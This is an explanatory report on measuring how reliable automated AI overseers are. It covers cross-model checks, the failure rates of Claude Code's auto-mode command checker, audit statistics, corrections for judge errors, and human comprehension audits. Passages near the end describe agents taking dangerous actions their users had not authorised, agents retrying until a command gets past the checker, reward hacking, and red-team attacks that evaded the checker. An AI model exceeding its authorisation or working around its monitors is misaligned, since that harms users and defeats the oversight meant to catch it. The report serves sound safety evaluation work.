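Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers. In the collections with several human raters, the raters were unanimous on only 5 of the 72 items that the Decider got wrong. When the judges say that a chatbot didn't discuss a topic "in depth" and the average rater says it did, the judges may be applying a stricter standard. A separate sample of medical conversations gives better evidence, because the physicians were unanimous on all 12 of the Decider's errors. The language-model judges again shared more errors than chance predicts, repeating the wrong verdict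 16 times out of 36 when independent errors would produce about 9, but most of their verdicts were right.

### A second opinion from another family

A second model can be useful even if its errors aren't fully independent of the first model's. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model read another's answer and measured the probability it assigned to each word. For example, when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War, Llama-3-8B confidently answered 1942. The correct year is 1941. Qwen2.5-7B gave 1942 a low probability, a sign that the answer might be wrong. The check takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to write anything.

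The researchers measured how often a wrong answer received a stronger warning than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 on average, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. The size of the ability gap between the two models made no clear difference. One of the best results came from two models of the same size but from different families. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.90 when checking OLMo-7B, whose own uncertainty was no better than chance.

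On TriviaQA, a test in which models write their own answers, a stronger verifier did help. Pairs with a large gap in accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small gap. A model of similar ability may lack the same facts and so judge a wrong answer plausible.

Models of the same size can differ in ability, as Qwen2.5-7B answered 72 percent of the MMLU questions correctly and OLMo-7B only 56 percent. Gorbett and Jana never tested a verifier that was less accurate than the model it checked, the case that matters most for overseeing very capable systems. They also tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters, and if Goel and colleagues are right about the trend, the most capable models have fewer differences for a verifier to exploit.

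On school mathematics problems, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.90 when the second model solved each problem itself and the software compared the two answers. This check takes more computation, and it uses the second model's answer as a reference that nobody has confirmed. If both models reach the same wrong answer, the comparison does not detect the error.

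## How can the reliability of an automated overseer be measured?

Measuring how often an overseer is right requires cases whose correct verdict is already known. A checking rule can supply the verdict for a calculation or a proof. For most other work, people have to supply it, but they use an automated overseer because they can't check everything. So they can test the overseer on only a small set of cases, which may differ from the cases it handles in use.

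### Where the known verdicts come from

One way to measure an automated overseer's reliability is to plant test cases. Anthropic did this with Claude Code, its programming agent, which runs commands on a user's computer. Users can approve commands themselves or turn on "auto mode", in which an AI model blocks commands that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests for approval. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these dangerous commands, and the AI model blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

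The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. We can also learn little from the result about commands whose danger is less obvious, and designers can plant only the failures they have thought of.

People can instead label a sample of real cases, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. An earlier version of the checker wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 commands from the company's staff. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real examples of the agent doing something dangerous that its user hadn't authorised. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. The sample also left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because each example came from a session where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Experts can also label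 cases wrongly, as DeepFact's planted errors showed.

Later outcomes are a third source. A program crashes or keeps working, and other laboratories repeat an experiment and reproduce its result or fail to. Outcomes can settle questions that no expert could answer in advance, but they arrive late and usually only for work that went ahead. For example, if an overseer stops an agent from deleting some files, nobody finds out whether deleting them would have caused harm.

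An overseer's measured reliability depends heavily on which cases the testers choose. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, tested auto mode on requests that made the user's aim clear but left the permitted scope or the risk vague.

| Cases | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted commands, all clearly dangerous | 11% |
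| 52 real actions that users hadn't authorised | 17% |
| Actions taken on deliberately vague requests | 81% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figure and Anthropic's 17 percent to differences in the cases tested. More than a third of the actions in their test were edits to files inside the project, which the checker doesn't examine. The checker still missed 70 percent of the dangerous actions it did examine.

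### When harm is rare

Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. An overseer catches 95 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

- Of the 100 harmful actions, it flags 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 999,900 harmless actions, it flags 9,999.

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags (0.94 percent) are right. A person who spent two minutes on each flag would need about 336 hours to find those 95 actions. For half the flags to be right, the overseer could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless actions.

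The flags are still useful, because a flagged action is 94 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. A second check can remove many false alarms. In Claude Code, a fast filter stops 8.5 percent of harmless commands, and a slower model reconsiders only the commands that the filter stopped. The second check reduces false alarms to 0.4 percent of harmless commands, but it raises the share of real dangerous actions that get through from 6.6 to 17 percent.

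### What a clean audit shows

People can also check a random sample of the actions an overseer approved. Suppose they check 300 and find no errors. If the true error rate among approvals is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is 0.99 percent, so the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 1 percent. For any large sample without errors, 3 divided by the sample size approximates the 95 percent upper bound.

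A bound of 1 percent gives little assurance when harm is rare. If the overseer approved all million actions in the earlier example, its error rate would be 1 in 10,000, and it would pass a 300-item audit 97 percent of the time. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would require checking about 30,000 approvals and finding no errors.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only six in ten, the upper bound rises to about 1.7 percent.

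### Correcting a count for the overseer's mistakes

Companies also use overseers to estimate how common a problem is, and the share of items flagged can be a poor estimate. The correction needs two figures. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of real failures that the overseer flags. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves alone. If the true failure rate is θ, the share of items flagged is

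p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents it for AI judges. If an overseer with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 97 percent flags 5 percent of items, the true rate is 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3 percent, and more than half of the flags are false.

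A small mistake about specificity can ruin the estimate. The next table keeps the other two figures fixed.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 98% | 3.4% |
| 97% | 2.3% |
| 96% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 0% |
| 94% | Below zero, which is impossible |

By contrast, lowering the sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent raises the estimate only from 2.3 to 2.6 percent. If the developers measured specificity on 100 harmless items and the overseer wrongly flagged three, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 91.5 to 99 percent, so the failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 4.5 percent.

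The correction works better when the problem is common. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a classifier flagged 26.1 percent of add-ons for AI agents as having security weaknesses. The correction raised this only to 26.5 percent, because the false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would reduce an observed rate of 6 percent to 0.3 percent. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for cases involving pregnancy, warns that a corrected count becomes meaningless when only about one record in a thousand is a real case. It therefore applies the correction only to records selected by a first stage, 78 percent of which are real cases.

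Even precise figures can mislead if they come from the wrong cases. An AI model that labels social media posts may make more mistakes on risky or widely viewed ones, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the validation sample the same way as the main sample. That isn't always possible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to pairs of comments by human reviewers, but its figures for the judge came from pairs involving AI reviews. It acknowledges that nobody had tested whether those figures also apply to the human pairs.

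*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that an AI judge can rank two models in the wrong order, and that correcting for its errors can make the result worse. The judge graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95 percent confidence interval that included only values favoring Qwen.

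The correction made the error larger because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is close to zero when a judge does little better than guessing. For Gemma's answers, this divisor was 0.09. Using separate sensitivity and specificity figures for each model removed the bias towards Qwen, but the interval then ranged from Gemma trailing by 64 points to Gemma leading by 53.

The formula can't help if an overseer never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee company in Singapore. Human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in 100 test conversations, but the automated check had passed all 100 of the conversations.

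The AI judge behind the check had noticed some of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected fault in 125. These notes didn't affect the final verdict, because the program that issued it didn't read them. That program failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Testing the judge alone would have made this system look better than it was.

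### Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

In April 2026, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues at University College London and Google DeepMind proposed a way to make better use of scarce human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* combines a small set of outputs labelled by both people and an AI judge with a much larger set labelled only by the judge.

Suppose people find 20 failures among 200 outputs. The judge catches 16 of these and wrongly flags 9 of the other 180. From these counts, the method estimates that the judge's sensitivity is probably between about 67 and 87 percent and its false-positive rate between about 4 and 7 percent. It then looks for the failure rate that best explains both sets of labels while keeping the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate within those ranges.

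In tests on toxic comments and unsafe AI responses, the method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9 percent compared with other methods. A version that grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated the judge's error rates for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30 percent. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

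The method assumes that the human labels are correct and that both sets are random samples of the same model's outputs. It makes the estimates steadier but introduces some bias. If the ranges exclude the judge's real error rates, more data won't remove that bias. Shen and colleagues show that an incorrect false-positive rate causes most of the error when failures are rare, for the same reason that specificity matters so much in the simpler formula.

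### Screening judges without known answers

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can choose a judge before any expert has graded anything. The October 2026 study used two small models trained to coach dental hygiene students. Five AI judges scored 1,200 responses on seven measures, such as correctness and safety. Three of the judges could run on the university's own computers, and the other two were commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

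One study checked whether each judge gave usable scores, whether it favoured models from its own family, and whether replacing it would change which coach looked better. The study also compared each local judge's rankings with those of the commercial judges. A local judge passed a measure if its agreement with the commercial judges was indistinguishable from the commercial judges' agreement with each other. Two local judges passed six of the seven measures, and the third passed one.

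This assumes that the commercial judges are a sensible standard, but they gave the same correctness score to only 44 percent of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged invented content in 39 percent of one coach's responses, while Claude flagged it in 19 percent. A local judge could fail the comparison because it was more accurate than either, or pass because it made the same errors.

Some problems with the judges were visible without expert grades. One coach sometimes ran on until it reached its length limit, usually adding repeated or unrelated text. A local judge gave these responses the same average score for correctness as the rest, and GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly more complete. Checks like these can expose a poor judge but can't show that a judge is accurate. DeShong and colleagues say this requires independent expert grades, a stage they proposed but didn't carry out.

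### Do people still understand the work?

Expert labels are useful only if the experts understand what they are labelling. That understanding is becoming harder to maintain at AI companies, because AI systems now write most of the code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined human review in public AI software projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments per line of changed code fell by 64 percent for changes with detectable AI use and by 54 percent for other changes. But people were also submitting much more code, and a lower rate of comments doesn't prove that reviewers understood it less.

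Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this understanding directly, in something like the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They choose some of the work at random.
2. They study it and then, at short notice, call in the people responsible.
3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.
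4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. At least one person must understand each important part.
5. After a fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until its staff can show that they understand it. Repeated failures can force it to withdraw earlier releases.

The staff don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody fully can. They can appeal, and a fail shouldn't affect their performance reviews.

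If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failing project. If only 5 percent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that staff might cram for the meeting and that auditors who depend on a company for access or income might hesitate to fail it. No AI company has yet tried the procedure. A pass would show that people can examine an overseer's verdicts, but it would not show that the verdicts are right.

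### When should an overseer refer a case to a person?

Abstention helps when an overseer can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong and a person would do better on them. Suppose it judges 1,000 items and gets 100 wrong, including 60 of the 200 it is least sure about. If it refers those 200 to people who are right 95 percent of the time, they make 10 mistakes, and the total falls from 100 to 50. If the overseer's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 items would contain only about 20 of its mistakes, and the total would fall only to 90. At five minutes an item, the review takes nearly 17 hours in both cases.

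People also become less careful when they have too much to review. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of individual requests but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, which suggests that people give more thought to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

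Auto mode therefore rarely interrupts the user. When the checker blocks a command, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue, and the user takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A careful review is easier to justify for these changes because they are less frequent and the harm from a mistake can far outweigh the reviewer's time.

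### New failures and systems that adapt

The average catch rate depends on the mix of failures in the test. If an overseer catches 95 percent of familiar failures and 20 percent of a new kind, it will score 95 percent on a test made up only of familiar ones. If half of next year's failures are of the new kind, it will catch 57.5 percent overall. Adding more familiar failures to the test would only make the 95 percent estimate more precise.

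The coffee company's judge scored conversations on whether the agent understood the customer, used the right tone and personalised its replies. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people found, such as losing track of an order or mishandling an allergy, fit none of these categories. The judge filed nearly all its notes about orders and confirmations under tone.

The overseen system may also change its behaviour in response to the check. If an overseer misses 5 percent of harmful attempts and the attempts are independent, an agent that can try 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one past it. Stopping the agent after three blocked attempts reduces this to 14 percent. But an agent that learns from each refusal can succeed more often than this, and training against the check can produce reward hacking.

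Testers can imitate some of this by searching for weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks on auto mode and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the checker. Apollo then tried a set that Anthropic had never seen. The checker caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and across both sets its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. This is good evidence that the improvement went beyond the shared examples. However, both sets came from Apollo, and another attacker might use different methods. Anthropic warns against treating the 7 percent as the miss rate in ordinary use.

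The bound from a clean audit has the same limitation, because it applies only to the approvals the auditors sampled from. If the company then installs a more capable agent, it can't use the 300 old approvals to estimate how often the overseer will miss the new agent's mistakes.
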